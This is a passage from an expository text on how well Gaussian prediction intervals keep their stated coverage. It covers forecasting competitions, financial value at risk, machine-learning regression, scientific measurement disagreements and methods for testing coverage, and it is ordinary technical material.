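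Gardner multiplied each standard deviation by the normal critical values, 1.645 and 1.96, and also by 3.16 and 4.47. The larger pair comes from Chebyshev's inequality and guarantees at least 90% and 95% coverage for any distribution, if the centre and standard deviation are right. The table shows the share of later values inside the intervals, mostly for a subset of 111 series he analysed in detail.

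| Steps ahead | Normal 90% | Normal 95% | Chebyshev 90% | Chebyshev 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 91.9% |
| 12 | 72.1% | 79.4% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
| 18 | 67.6% | 76.5% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| All horizons | 72.9% | 79.1% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| All horizons, 1,001 series | 72.7% | 78.2% | 91.8% | 96.4% |

The normal 95% intervals missed about four times as often as they should have. Coverage was lowest six steps ahead and then rose, probably because the mix of series changed. The annual series, which had the worst coverage, dropped out after six steps, and the quarterly series after eight. From nine steps on, only monthly series remained, and coverage varied between 73.5% and 83.8% with no clear trend.

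The 1,528 forecasts from the 111 series are far from independent, since up to 18 of them share a series and a starting point. Even if each series counted as a single observation, the standard error of the 79.1% would be only about four percentage points.

Gardner also grouped the 111 series by the number of observations available for fitting.

| Fitted observations | Series | Normal 95% | Chebyshev 95% |
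|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 17 | 57.3% | 82.7% |
| 20–29 | 6 | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| 30–39 | 16 | 81.4% | 95.6% |
| 40–49 | 13 | 76.0% | 98.5% |
| 50–59 | 16 | 80.1% | 95.8% |
| Over 60 | 43 | 79.8% | 95.4% |

Coverage was very poor for the shortest series and stopped improving beyond 20 observations. Errors in the estimated parameters can't explain why it levelled off, because they shrink as the series gets longer. In the simulation by Snyder and colleagues, where the model had the correct form, coverage kept rising with series length and reached 92% of the nominal level with 72 observations. Gardner's longest series reached only 84%. Most of the remaining shortfall must have come from a problem that more data doesn't fix, such as a wrong model or a change in the series itself.

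Gardner favours the second explanation and gives the example of a quarterly series that changed direction sharply soon after the forecasts began. The normal 95% intervals contained three of the eight later values, while the Chebyshev intervals contained all eight. He also cites a study that found about 80% coverage on the same 111 series with a different family of models, so the problem was not limited to exponential smoothing.

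### How much was scale and how much was shape

Gardner argued that the wider intervals succeeded because the errors were not normal and, more importantly, because errors were larger on later data than on fitted data. He applied four different multipliers to the same standard deviations, so his figures allow a check that he did not make.

Suppose the errors were normal and centred on zero, but every stated standard deviation was too small by a factor c. An interval extending k stated standard deviations on each side of the forecast would then have coverage 2Φ(k/c) − 1. The observed coverage at k = 1.96 was 79.1%. Since 79.1% of normal outcomes lie within 1.256 true standard deviations of the mean, c would be 1.96/1.256, or about 1.56.

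| Multiplier k | Coverage, 111 series | True standard deviations needed for that coverage | Implied factor c | Implied factor c, 1,001 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 72.9% | 1.10 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 1.96 | 79.1% | 1.26 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| 3.16 | 90.8% | 1.68 | 1.88 | 1.82 |
| 4.47 | 95.8% | 2.03 | 2.20 | 2.13 |

The factor c rises by almost half across the rows, whereas it would be constant if scale were the only problem. With a constant factor of 1.5, the widest intervals would have missed 0.3% of later values, but they missed 4.2%. The pooled errors therefore had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

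The wrong distribution shape can't explain all the misses either, because the stated standard deviations were too small. Of the standardised errors (error divided by stated standard deviation) in the 111 series, 4.2% exceeded 4.47 in size, so their squares were at least 20. Another 5.0% were between 3.16 and 4.47 (squares of at least 10), 11.7% between 1.96 and 3.16 (at least 3.84) and 6.2% between 1.645 and 1.96 (at least 2.71). Even if all the other errors were zero, the average squared standardised error would be almost 2, when it should be 1. The root mean square error was therefore at least 1.4 times the stated standard deviation, whatever the shape of the distribution. The same calculation gives a factor of at least 2.1 for the annual series.

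That excess includes any misses caused by error in the interval's centre. A forecast that misses a turning point is wrong in the same direction for many steps, but Gardner's tables don't separate misses above the interval from misses below it.

The heavy tails may themselves come from misstated standard deviations, as they did when the shop pooled ordinary and festival weeks. Suppose each forecast error is normally distributed, but the stated standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.1 for 70% of the forecasts and by a factor of 3 for the other 30%. Coverage at the four multipliers would then be 73.1%, 79.4%, 91.0% and 95.9%, each within 0.3 percentage points of Gardner's result.

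This mixture fits well partly because its three parameters were chosen to match only four numbers. A single t distribution with between two and three degrees of freedom, used for every series, would also come close. If the mixture is right, the forecaster needs better standard deviations for the badly forecast series, whereas if the t distribution is right, the forecaster needs a larger critical value for every series. Pooled coverage isn't enough to decide between them, but coverage broken down by series might be.

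### The objection that wide intervals are useless

Chatfield and Yar objected in 1991 that Gardner's standard deviations often failed to grow with the horizon. In *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993), Chatfield added that the intervals were sometimes too wide to be useful in practice. He warned in his later chapter that 95% intervals widened in this way can become so wide that the user learns little from them except that the future is very uncertain. For the shop, the Chebyshev multiplier would widen 100 ± 19.6 to 100 ± 44.7.

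On Gardner's data, however, the extra width was mostly necessary. A multiplier of 3.16 gave 90.8% coverage and 4.47 gave 95.8%, so covering 95% with those standard deviations required a multiplier of a little over 4. A narrower interval would have been easier to use but would have overstated the forecasts' accuracy.

The objection is stronger for individual series. In the mixture above, the well-forecast 70% of series need a multiplier of only 2.2, so the Chebyshev interval is twice as wide as it should be. The other 30% need 5.9, and the Chebyshev interval's coverage for them is only 86%. A single large multiplier gets the average coverage right because intervals that are too wide for most series offset those that are too narrow for the rest. Gardner himself says the method is not guaranteed to do as well on other data.

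To make interval limits depend less on a single multiplier, Taylor and Bunn (1999) estimated the quantiles of the fitted errors directly as a function of the forecast horizon in *A Quantile Regression Approach to Generating Prediction Intervals*. They obtained good results on M-competition data.

Chatfield prefers to keep the normal formula but state a lower coverage level, usually 90% and perhaps 80%, to avoid relying on the tails. He also mentions a proposal by the econometrician Clive Granger to publish 50% intervals, but thinks a one-in-two chance of missing is undesirable.

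A lower coverage level helps if the tails are the wrong shape, but not if the standard deviation is too small. Gardner's normal 90% intervals fell 17 percentage points short of their target, slightly more than his 95% intervals did. The mixture that reproduces his figures would give about 63% coverage for an 80% interval and 38% for a 50% interval. Chatfield limits his advice to reasonably well-behaved series, and he wants forecasters to tell users that the interval assumes the future will be like the past.

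### What the model's formula leaves out

Gardner's standard deviations came from past fitted errors, but intervals from a model's own variance formula have had similar problems. In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000) gave each smoothing method an explicit probability model that software can use to calculate an interval. They applied the models to data from the M-competition and M3, a later competition in the series.

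Rob Hyndman later summarised the coverage results from the version of this work published in 2002 in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on his blog, Hyndsight. He wrote that nominal 95% intervals from these models may cover only 71% to 87% of later values. If the errors were normal, the stated standard deviations would have been too small by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, which is close to the range in Gardner's data.

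The post lists four sources of uncertainty: the random error in each period, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the past data will continue. The usual formula includes only the first.

Hyndman illustrates the second with a random walk with drift, in which each value equals the last one plus a constant c and a random error. In his simulated example, the forecaster has 50 observations and predicts up to 40 steps ahead. The random errors contribute a variance of hσ² after h steps. The forecaster estimates c from the 49 observed changes, so the estimate has variance σ²/49. Any error in c accumulates at every step, which adds h²σ²/49. The full variance is

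hσ²(1 + h/49)

A small error in the trend has little effect on next month's forecast but becomes serious over three years. Leaving out the second term understates the standard deviation by 1% one step ahead. Forty steps ahead, the correct standard deviation is 1.35 times the stated one, so a nominal 95% interval covers 85%.

Chatfield's reasons for narrow intervals overlap with Hyndman's. Besides estimated parameters, a wrongly identified model and a model that changes over time, he includes non-normal errors and forecasts that depend on other variables the forecaster must also predict. For example, error in a forecast of next year's income adds error to a sales forecast based on it. Only non-normality directly concerns the shape of the distribution. The other four mainly make the errors larger than stated or shift their centre, so a better critical value doesn't address them.

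Chatfield's examples of changes in the model are the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War, which abruptly altered many economic series. He doubts that any method of computing intervals succeeds after such a break. A forecaster can still allow for breaks on average if the record of past errors covers some earlier ones.

Later competitions tested intervals on a larger scale. M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, asked entrants for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. Its organisers reported that the two most accurate methods also came close to the stated coverage, whereas forecasting methods usually underestimate uncertainty. So the shortfall isn't inevitable, even across many varied series. M5, held in 2020 on Walmart's daily sales, asked for nine quantiles of each outcome, which were the median and the limits of four intervals with coverage levels from 50% to 99%.

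### Normal intervals based on genuine forecast errors

The rolling procedure of Lee and Scholtes, described earlier, measures errors on data the model has not seen. It can also separate the effects of scale and shape. Lee and Scholtes computed one interval from the mean and standard deviation of those errors with a normal critical value, and another from the errors' quantiles. Because both use the same errors, the two intervals differ only in whether they assume a normal shape. A third interval came from the model's formula.

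In their simulations, each series had 120 observations and the intervals had a stated coverage of 80%. In the first four of the table's five cases, each value equals 0.85 times the previous one plus a random error, so the series keeps returning to its average.

| Case | Model's formula | Normal, past errors | Quantiles of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, normal errors, 1 step | 78.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
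| Right model, exponential errors, 1 step | 89.1% | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Forecast too high by one standard deviation, 1 step | 59.5% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Forecaster wrongly assumes a random walk, 10 steps | 91.6% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| True random walk, forecaster assumes a return to the average, 10 steps | 67.5% | 72.8% | 71.2% |

In the second row, the wrong shape makes coverage too high, as it did for the supplier's exponential delays. In the third row, the formula does not include the bias, so coverage drops by 20 percentage points. The interval based on past errors shifts to correct for the bias and loses almost no coverage.

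The last two rows show that a wrong model can make intervals too wide or too narrow. A random walk's forecast error variance grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, but for a series that returns to its average, it levels off. Mistaking such a series for a random walk makes long-range intervals too wide, and the opposite mistake makes them too narrow. Basing the intervals on past forecast errors reduces the problem, but doesn't remove it with 120 observations.

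Lee and Scholtes then forecast nine inflation-adjusted exchange rates against the US dollar, using monthly data from 1974 onwards. Economists disagree about whether such rates return to a long-run average, so it was unclear which model to use. The table shows their published coverage figures, averaged over the nine currencies, for one-month-ahead forecasts from a model that assumes the rates do return to an average.

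| Stated coverage | Model's formula | Normal, past errors | Quantiles of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 48.8% |
| 80% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

At the 80% and 95% levels, normal intervals did as well as intervals built from the errors' own quantiles. Lee and Scholtes conclude that the normal assumption was not the main source of uncertainty about the model in this case. At the 50% level, the shape of the error distribution had a small effect. The normal interval covered too much, as it does when errors have moderately heavy tails, while the quantile interval came close to the target.

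Even the formula worked well one month ahead, but further ahead its performance depended heavily on the choice of model and varied a lot between currencies. The intervals based on past errors were much more stable. The nine exchange rates are all against the dollar and tend to move together, so they provide less evidence than nine unrelated series would.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested a similar idea on long-range projections. Each year, the US Energy Information Administration publishes an outlook with a reference projection for quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales. Kaack and colleagues compared four ways of putting a probability distribution around 18 of these projections:

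- a normal distribution with the standard deviation of past projection errors
- a normal distribution with the standard deviation of past changes in the quantity itself
- the past projection errors as they stood, including any bias
- the same errors shifted so that their median was zero

They used projections and outcomes up to 2002 to set up the distributions and tested them on outlooks from 2003 to 2014. The first method did best for nine of the 18 quantities, the second for three, the shifted errors for four and the unshifted errors for two. For prices, they used logarithms of the errors because price errors are strongly skewed in the original units.

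The normal distribution probably did well because the record was too short to estimate anything more detailed, with at most about 30 errors per horizon and fewer at the longer ones. When a normal distribution is centred on the projection, only its standard deviation has to be estimated from that record, whereas the irregularities in the full error distribution all come from a few past events. Recentring also failed for most quantities because the past bias did not persist.

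This result does not show that 95% intervals contained 95% of outcomes. Kaack and colleagues ranked the methods by the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between the whole predicted distribution and the outcome. The score favors narrow distributions as well as accurate probabilities, and it gives little weight to the far tails. The test was also small, with at most 11 outlooks per horizon and five at the nine-year horizon.

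The agency's own scenarios failed most clearly. On average, the range from the lowest to the highest contained only 14% of actual values. The agency designs the scenarios to show the effect of changing a few assumptions and doesn't assign them probabilities, but a reader who treated the range as a prediction interval would have been badly misled.

Kaack and colleagues' standard deviations are also relevant to Chatfield's objection about width. For oil prices ten years ahead, the logarithmic errors had a standard deviation of 0.965. If the agency projects a price of $100 a barrel, the 95% interval runs from about $15 to $660. At five years, the standard deviation is 0.577 and the interval is $32 to $310. Such wide ranges are of little use for setting a budget, but narrowing them would require more accurate forecasts than the agency has made in the past. For petroleum consumption, the ten-year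 interval runs from about 20% below the projection to 35% above it.

### Extreme losses in financial markets

Banks use the normal distribution at higher coverage levels than most forecasters do. They often measure trading risk by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with a small stated probability, such as 1% a day. Under the normal distribution, the 1% limit lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. If volatility rises by 50% and the bank doesn't update its standard deviation, losses exceed the limit on 6% of days.

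In August 2007, David Viniar, chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had been seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, a daily loss that large has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. With 250 trading days a year, it should happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years.

An outdated standard deviation is a more plausible explanation for the losses in the remark than heavy tails alone. If the true standard deviation that week was ten times the stated one, each loss was only 2.5 true standard deviations. If daily returns instead followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the stated standard deviation, a loss of 25 standard deviations would still occur only about once in 15,000 years, and independent losses of that size would almost never fall on consecutive days.

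Updating the standard deviation daily removes only part of this problem. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* corrected returns for changing volatility and still found heavy tails. A bank that needs a limit exceeded on only one day in a thousand therefore has to correct the shape of the distribution as well as its standard deviation.

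## How Gaussian intervals have performed in regression and measurement

Many of the business and economic forecasts above failed because the series changed after forecasters had measured their errors. Regression tests mostly avoid this problem, because researchers usually split one dataset at random, fit the model to one part and test it on the other. In these tests, Gaussian intervals have often come close to their stated coverage at the 90% and 95% levels, provided the standard deviation included all the noise. They have done much worse for scientific measurements, where the stated uncertainties leave out errors nobody noticed.

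### Random forests with recalibrated standard deviations

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. In 2024, Jacobs and colleagues published random-forest predictions for 33 datasets of material properties, with a standard deviation for each prediction. They had recalibrated the standard deviations with a polynomial formula. Pernot divided each error by its recalibrated standard deviation and measured coverage at one and 1.96 standard deviations.

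The one-standard-deviation intervals covered more than the 67% target in all 33 datasets. Pernot could test the 1.96-standard-deviation intervals on 23 datasets. In 18 of them, coverage was statistically compatible with a value between 94.5% and 95.5%. In the other five, coverage was slightly too high, but never above 97%.

Overstated standard deviations alone would not produce this pattern. If the errors were normal and 75% of them fell within one stated standard deviation, the stated value would be 15% too large and the 95% interval would cover 97.6%. The earlier t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the right variance gives about 75% and 95% for the same two intervals. Pernot also fitted t distributions to the standardised errors and got a good fit in 31 of the 33 datasets. The fitted degrees of freedom ranged from 1, which is extremely heavy-tailed, to 1,743, which is practically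 normal.

Pernot excluded the other ten datasets because their tails were too heavy. With about three degrees of freedom or fewer, even a correct standard deviation no longer guarantees coverage near 95%, so coverage can't be used to test whether the standard deviation is right. The pass rate of 18 out of 23 therefore leaves out the datasets least suited to a normal curve.

For the 18 datasets that passed, Pernot sorted the predictions by stated standard deviation into 20 equal groups and measured 95% coverage in each. Very few groups failed, though the worst dataset had four failures, and its standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.3 seemed consistently too small. The recalibrated standard deviations were therefore about right for both confident and unconfident predictions, but coverage could still differ between kinds of material.

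The tails also depend on the prediction method. Pernot's earlier collection of nine datasets included three methods applied to data on perovskites, a family of crystals. A t distribution fitted to the standardised errors had a ν of 8.2 for linear regression, 4.9 for a random forest and 0.85 for a Gaussian process, although the fit for the Gaussian process was poor. The methods ranked the same way on diffusion data, with ν of 15.1, 7.9 and 2.7. At least some of the heaviness must therefore come from how each method predicts its means and variances.

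### Ten datasets before and after recalibration

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, tested several methods on ten datasets with a target of 90% coverage. They repeated each test on 50 random splits of the data. Five of the methods used a normal critical value, 1.645, but they obtained the standard deviation differently:

- A dropout ensemble runs one neural network 50 times, randomly switching off part of it each time, and takes the standard deviation of the 50 predictions.
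- A dropout network with a variance output adds its own estimate of the noise to that spread.
- A deep ensemble combines five separately trained networks, each with a variance output.
- An exact Gaussian process and a faster approximate version calculate the variance from the assumed covariance.

For comparison, the table includes quantile regression, in which a network predicts the interval's limits directly, without assuming a normal distribution. The last column shows coverage after conformal recalibration, which adjusts the intervals using errors on data not used for fitting.

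| Method | Coverage, lowest to highest dataset | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout ensemble | 31–96% | 90–91% |
| Dropout with variance output | 87–100% | 90–91% |
| Deep ensemble | 88–99.5% | 89–91% |
| Exact Gaussian process (eight datasets) | 78–93% | 86–90% |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 89–98% | 89–90% |
| Quantile regression | 81–99.7% | 90% |

The dropout ensemble had by far the lowest coverage because its standard deviation leaves out the noise in individual outcomes. On power plant data, its intervals covered 35% of outcomes, which means its standard deviation was too small by a factor of 3.6 if the errors were normal and centred on zero. Adding the variance output, with the same critical value, made the intervals four times as wide and raised coverage to 94%.

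Dropping the normal assumption doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Quantile regression doesn't assume normality, yet its coverage varied about as much as that of the Gaussian methods with a noise estimate. Accurate predictions can also come with poor coverage. On data from a ship's propulsion system, the exact Gaussian process explained almost all the variance in the outcomes, but its intervals covered only 78% of them.

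#### Very skewed targets

In two of the datasets, the target was the number of comments on Facebook posts and on blog posts. Most posts get few comments and a few get a great many, so the targets had a skewness of 14.3 and 12.7. On both datasets, the Gaussian methods with a noise estimate produced intervals that were far too wide, covering 96% to 98% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%.

The results for the approximate Gaussian process show how the shape of the error distribution caused this. Dewolf and colleagues rescaled each target to a standard deviation of 1. On the Facebook data, the model explained 38.5% of the variance, which leaves errors with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.385) = 0.78. A 90% Gaussian interval with that standard deviation is 2.58 wide, and the average width in the test was 2.57. The model's standard deviation was therefore about right, but a few huge errors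 accounted for most of the variance, and nearly all other outcomes fell well inside the interval.

That interval was three times as wide as the range containing the central 90% of all the comment counts, which was 0.86 and could be found without a model. Recalibration narrowed the Gaussian process's intervals to 0.79, only slightly less than that range. Recalibrated quantile regression reached 90% coverage with an average width of 0.29.

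The two kinds of network with variance outputs gave even wider intervals, on average about a hundred times wider than the others, and Dewolf and colleagues left these widths out of the results for that reason. They suggest that such intervals might be reasonable for extreme cases about which the model has almost no information, but an average interval that wide is useless for an ordinary post. Taking logarithms of the comment counts improved the predictions but not the intervals, possibly because so many posts get no comments.

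#### What recalibration cost

Recalibration brought average coverage to between 89% and 91% in every case except the exact Gaussian process on the ship data, which reached 86%. The deep ensemble had covered 94% on the power-plant data, so recalibration narrowed its intervals by 11%.

However, the adjustment required setting aside half the training data. On simulated data from a robot arm, the deep ensemble trained on the remaining half explained 70% of the variance instead of 93%. Its recalibrated intervals were 58% wider than the originals, even though coverage fell from 95% to 90%. Setting aside only a quarter of the data made intervals 7% narrower on average across the tests without significantly changing coverage. When Dewolf and colleagues recalibrated on the training data itself, coverage dropped sharply for some models because the errors on that data were too small.

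The networks in this comparison had a single hidden layer of 64 units, so the exact figures apply to small models from 2021. The comparison tested only average coverage, and only at the 90% level. Later tests of Gaussian processes used higher levels, where the shape of the error distribution matters more.

### Gaussian processes with the right and the wrong model

Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, measured how often Gaussian-process intervals missed at three coverage levels, using two simulations and four small real datasets. In the first simulation, the model was exactly right. In the second, one observation in ten had a noise standard deviation ten times that of the others. All the rows below except the last use the squared exponential covariance, a common choice that assumes a very smooth function.

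| Data | Misses at 90% | Misses at 95% | Misses at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Simulation, right model | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Simulation with noisy observations | 8.5% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Boston house prices | 8.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Car fuel consumption | 8.5% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Servo mechanism | 9.0% | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Computer processors | 12.6% | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| t distribution, ν = 5, right variance | 8.7% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

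With the correct model, the miss rates matched the targets at all three levels. The simulation with noisy observations had too few misses at 90% and too many at 99%, as in the shop's festival weeks. The house-price and fuel data show nearly the same pattern, so their standard deviations were roughly right and their errors were heavy-tailed.

The processor intervals missed too often at every level, so their standard deviations were also too small. But that alone can't explain the miss rates, because with normal errors the stated standard deviation would have to be too small by a factor of 1.07 to give the miss rate at 90% and by a factor of 1.35 to give the one at 99%.

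Papadopoulos tried four other covariance functions, and none brought the 99% intervals close to their target on any of the four datasets. He then built conformal intervals, which used the Gaussian process's variances but took the critical value from ranked errors. At the 99% level, these missed between 0.7% and 1.1% of outcomes. As expected with heavy tails, they were 1.4 to 2.3 times as wide as the Gaussian intervals at that level but, on three of the datasets, 7% to 11% narrower at the 90% level. On the processor data, they were 1% wider at the 90% level.

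#### When the function is rougher than the model assumes

A wrong covariance can also make the variance much too small. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, fitted the squared exponential covariance to simulated functions that were as smooth as it assumes, or rougher. The intervals were for the underlying function, not for a new noisy observation. The table shows the range of coverage across three prediction points for nominal 95% intervals, with 100 observations on a regular grid.

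| True function | Standard interval | Allowing for parameter error | Rivera's corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As smooth as assumed | 94–95% | 96% | 99% |
| Slightly rougher | 88–91% | 89–94% | 96–97% |
| Moderately rougher | 82–86% | 85–88% | 94–95% |
| Much rougher | 63–69% | 69–74% | 86–88% |

Coverage stayed low with more data. For the roughest functions, the standard intervals covered 62% to 75% with 36 observations and 63% to 69% with 100. Rivera proves that the extra prediction error from assuming the wrong smoothness approaches a positive constant as observations fill the region, while the error from estimating parameters shrinks to zero. That is why the intervals in the third column, which allow only for parameter error, improved coverage so little.

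Rivera's interval makes two corrections. The first multiplies the model's variance by the ratio of squared errors to predicted variances in cross-validation, where the model predicts observations left out of the fitting. The second replaces 1.96 with a value from a t distribution, whose degrees of freedom depend on how heavy-tailed the standardised errors are. The coverage figures are only for the two corrections together, but we can roughly estimate the effect of each from other published averages.

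For moderately rougher functions, the standard intervals were 1.48 to 1.60 wide on average, and the corrected intervals were 2.14 to 2.16 wide. The corrected variances averaged 0.26 to 0.28, which with a multiplier of 1.96 would give widths of about 2.0 to 2.1. The variance correction therefore accounted for most of the increase, and the tail correction added roughly 5% to the width.

Scale was also the main problem for the roughest functions. Near the centre of the region, the true error variance was about 4.3 times the stated variance, so the true standard deviation was about 2.1 times the stated one. With normal errors, a nominal 95% interval would then cover 65%, close to the 63% in the simulation. The corrected intervals were only 1.7 times as wide as the standard ones, so they still missed too often.

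When the assumed smoothness was right, the corrected interval near the centre was 70% wider than the standard one, which already had 94% coverage. Rivera considers the extra width acceptable because analysts rarely know the exact covariance. Assuming the wrong smoothness would probably do less harm to intervals for a new observation, because the fitted model tends to treat some of the function's roughness as noise and so overestimates the noise variance.

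### Disagreements between scientific measurements

A laboratory usually reports a result with a standard uncertainty, which is its estimate of the standard deviation of the error. Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, examined about 41,000 such results for 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. The true values are mostly unknown, so he compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. For results x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

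z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory reports 10.0 ± 0.3 and another reports 10.5 ± 0.4 for the same quantity, their combined uncertainty is 0.5, and z, the size of the difference divided by the combined uncertainty, is 1. If the errors are independent and normal and the uncertainties are correct, z should exceed 1.96 in 5% of pairs. The first result plus or minus 1.96 combined uncertainties is therefore a 95% prediction interval for the second laboratory's result.

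A quantity measured ten times gives 45 pairs of measurements, so Bailey weighted the pairs to make that quantity count ten times rather than 45. He then fitted a t distribution to the values of z. The fitted distribution's core width should be 1 if the errors are normal and the uncertainties are correct.

| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | Multiplier for 95% | Fitted ν | Core width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
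| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 | 1.6 | 1.62 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.05 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.18 |
| Stable particles only | 9.1% | 0.7% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | infinite | 1 |

In the comparisons between laboratories, which ranged from chemistry to toxicology, 12% of pairs disagreed by more than five combined uncertainties. An interval would have to extend nine combined uncertainties on each side to contain 95% of the second results. The fitted ν of 1.6 is close to the Cauchy distribution's value of 1. Even for stable particles, which are easier to study than others, the 95% multiplier was 2.5.

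#### Understated uncertainties or the wrong shape

At the 95% level, understated uncertainties account for nearly all the excess in particle physics and medicine. The standard deviation of a fitted t curve is its core width times √(ν/(ν − 2)), which gives 2.0 for particle physics and 1.9 for medicine. Multiplying these by 1.96 gives 3.9 and 3.7, slightly more than the 3.7 and 3.5 needed for 95% coverage. If researchers had known the actual standard deviation of the disagreements, the normal critical value would have worked well at this level.

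The shape of the curve also matters further out in the tails. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 2.0 puts 1.3% of particle-physics pairs beyond z = 5, about half the observed 2.4%. It puts less than one pair in a million beyond z = 10, where Bailey found 0.4%. For nuclear physics and the comparisons between laboratories, the fitted ν is below 2, so the fitted curve has infinite variance and no finite correction to the standard deviation would match it.

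Understated uncertainties may still explain the heavy tails if some are understated by much more than others. If the combined uncertainty were too small by a factor of 1.05 for 80% of particle-physics pairs and by a factor of 3.2 for the rest, normal errors would put 15% of pairs above z = 2 and 2.4% above z = 5, almost the same as Bailey's figures. This would also explain why the core width is close to 1. But these two groups can't reproduce the pairs beyond z = 10, so a few uncertainties would have to be understated by even more.

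Results from six national laboratories support this explanation. For physical standards such as length and mass, ν was about 10 and the core width was 0.90, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.01, so the laboratories' stated uncertainties were almost exactly right. When the same laboratories measured chemicals, such as mercury in salmon, ν was about 2 and the core width was 1.39, probably because they understood the sources of error less well than for physical standards.

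Chemists call the missing part "dark uncertainty". Bailey cites a study by Thompson and Ellison of 28 comparisons between laboratories. In six of them, the scatter expected from the stated uncertainties was less than a fifth of the scatter observed.

Many of these missing errors are biases. A laboratory with a miscalibrated instrument gets results that are consistently too high or too low, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the problem. Its interval therefore has the wrong centre. Across many laboratories, different biases look like extra spread. At the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, leakage currents from electric trains disturbed the magnetic field, and physicists didn't suspect this during the first five years of operation.

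Some disagreements result from mistakes that no reasonable multiplier could cover. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 becquerels per kilogram with an uncertainty of 0.82, which Bailey describes as an apparent mistake.

Bailey expects that the tails in physics would be even heavier without biases that make published results agree too well. Physics results published close together in time agreed better than results published years apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations influenced them. Researchers are also likely to recheck a surprising result before publishing it, which removes some of the largest disagreements from the record.

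## Testing whether an interval keeps its stated coverage

Bailey had to compare laboratories with each other because nobody knew the true values. Forecasters eventually learn each outcome, so they can test their intervals directly. They should test only on outcomes they did not use to fit the model, estimate the standard deviation or adjust the interval.

Suppose the shop has 200 such weeks, each with a nominal 95% interval. Demand fell outside the interval in 18 of them, 15 times above it and three times below.

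### Counting misses

**Count all the misses.** The shop expected 10 and got 18, so its empirical coverage is 91%.

**A binomial interval shows the uncertainty in the empirical coverage.** If the true coverage is p and the misses are independent, the empirical coverage over n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.95 and n = 200 this is 1.5 percentage points, so a correct interval will usually show coverage between 92% and 98%. The shop's 91% is outside that range. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommended for benchmark scores, puts the shop's true coverage between 86.2% and 94.2%. Pernot uses a slightly wider version with a continuity correction.

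Very small records provide almost no evidence of whether an interval keeps its stated coverage. *Evaluating a prediction interval*, an online tutorial, works through six forecasts with one miss, so observed coverage is 83% against a target of 95%. But an interval with true coverage of 95% would miss at least once in 26% of six-forecast records.

Detecting a small shortfall in coverage takes a large record. The gap between 94.7% and 95% equals 1.96 standard errors at about 20,000 cases, and even then a test would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 40,000 cases. The earlier figure of 30,000 for the t distribution with five degrees of freedom is higher than 20,000 because its shortfall before rounding is 0.25 points rather than 0.3. With records this large, a test can also reject an interval for an error too small to matter, so Pernot accepts any dataset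 whose binomial interval overlaps the range from 94.5% to 95.5%.

The binomial formula understates the margin of error when misses tend to occur together. Suppose the 200 forecasts cover 20 weeks at each of ten shops, and misses at the same shop have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the empirical coverage is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the margin grows from 3 points to 6.6.

Counting misses above and below the interval separately shows whether they fall mostly on one side. If a miss were equally likely on either side, 18 misses would split 15 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, only 0.8% of the time. A standard deviation that is too small can't explain such a split on its own, because it adds misses on both sides.

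**A forecaster can repeat the test at several coverage levels** using the same standardised errors and changing only k. This helps because coverage at one standard deviation depends on the middle of the distribution, while coverage at three depends on the tails. In 1,000 cases, an interval of three standard deviations should miss 2.7 times on average if the errors are normal and 11.7 times if they follow the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Seven or more misses would occur in 2% of 1,000-case records with normal errors and in 95% of those with t-distributed errors.

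**The coverage check can be repeated within groups of cases.** Pernot grouped the materials data by stated standard deviation. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, also suggest grouping by other characteristics. Their guide covers estimating blood pressure and other health measures from optical pulse sensors, where signal quality is an obvious choice. The shop might group by season or location.

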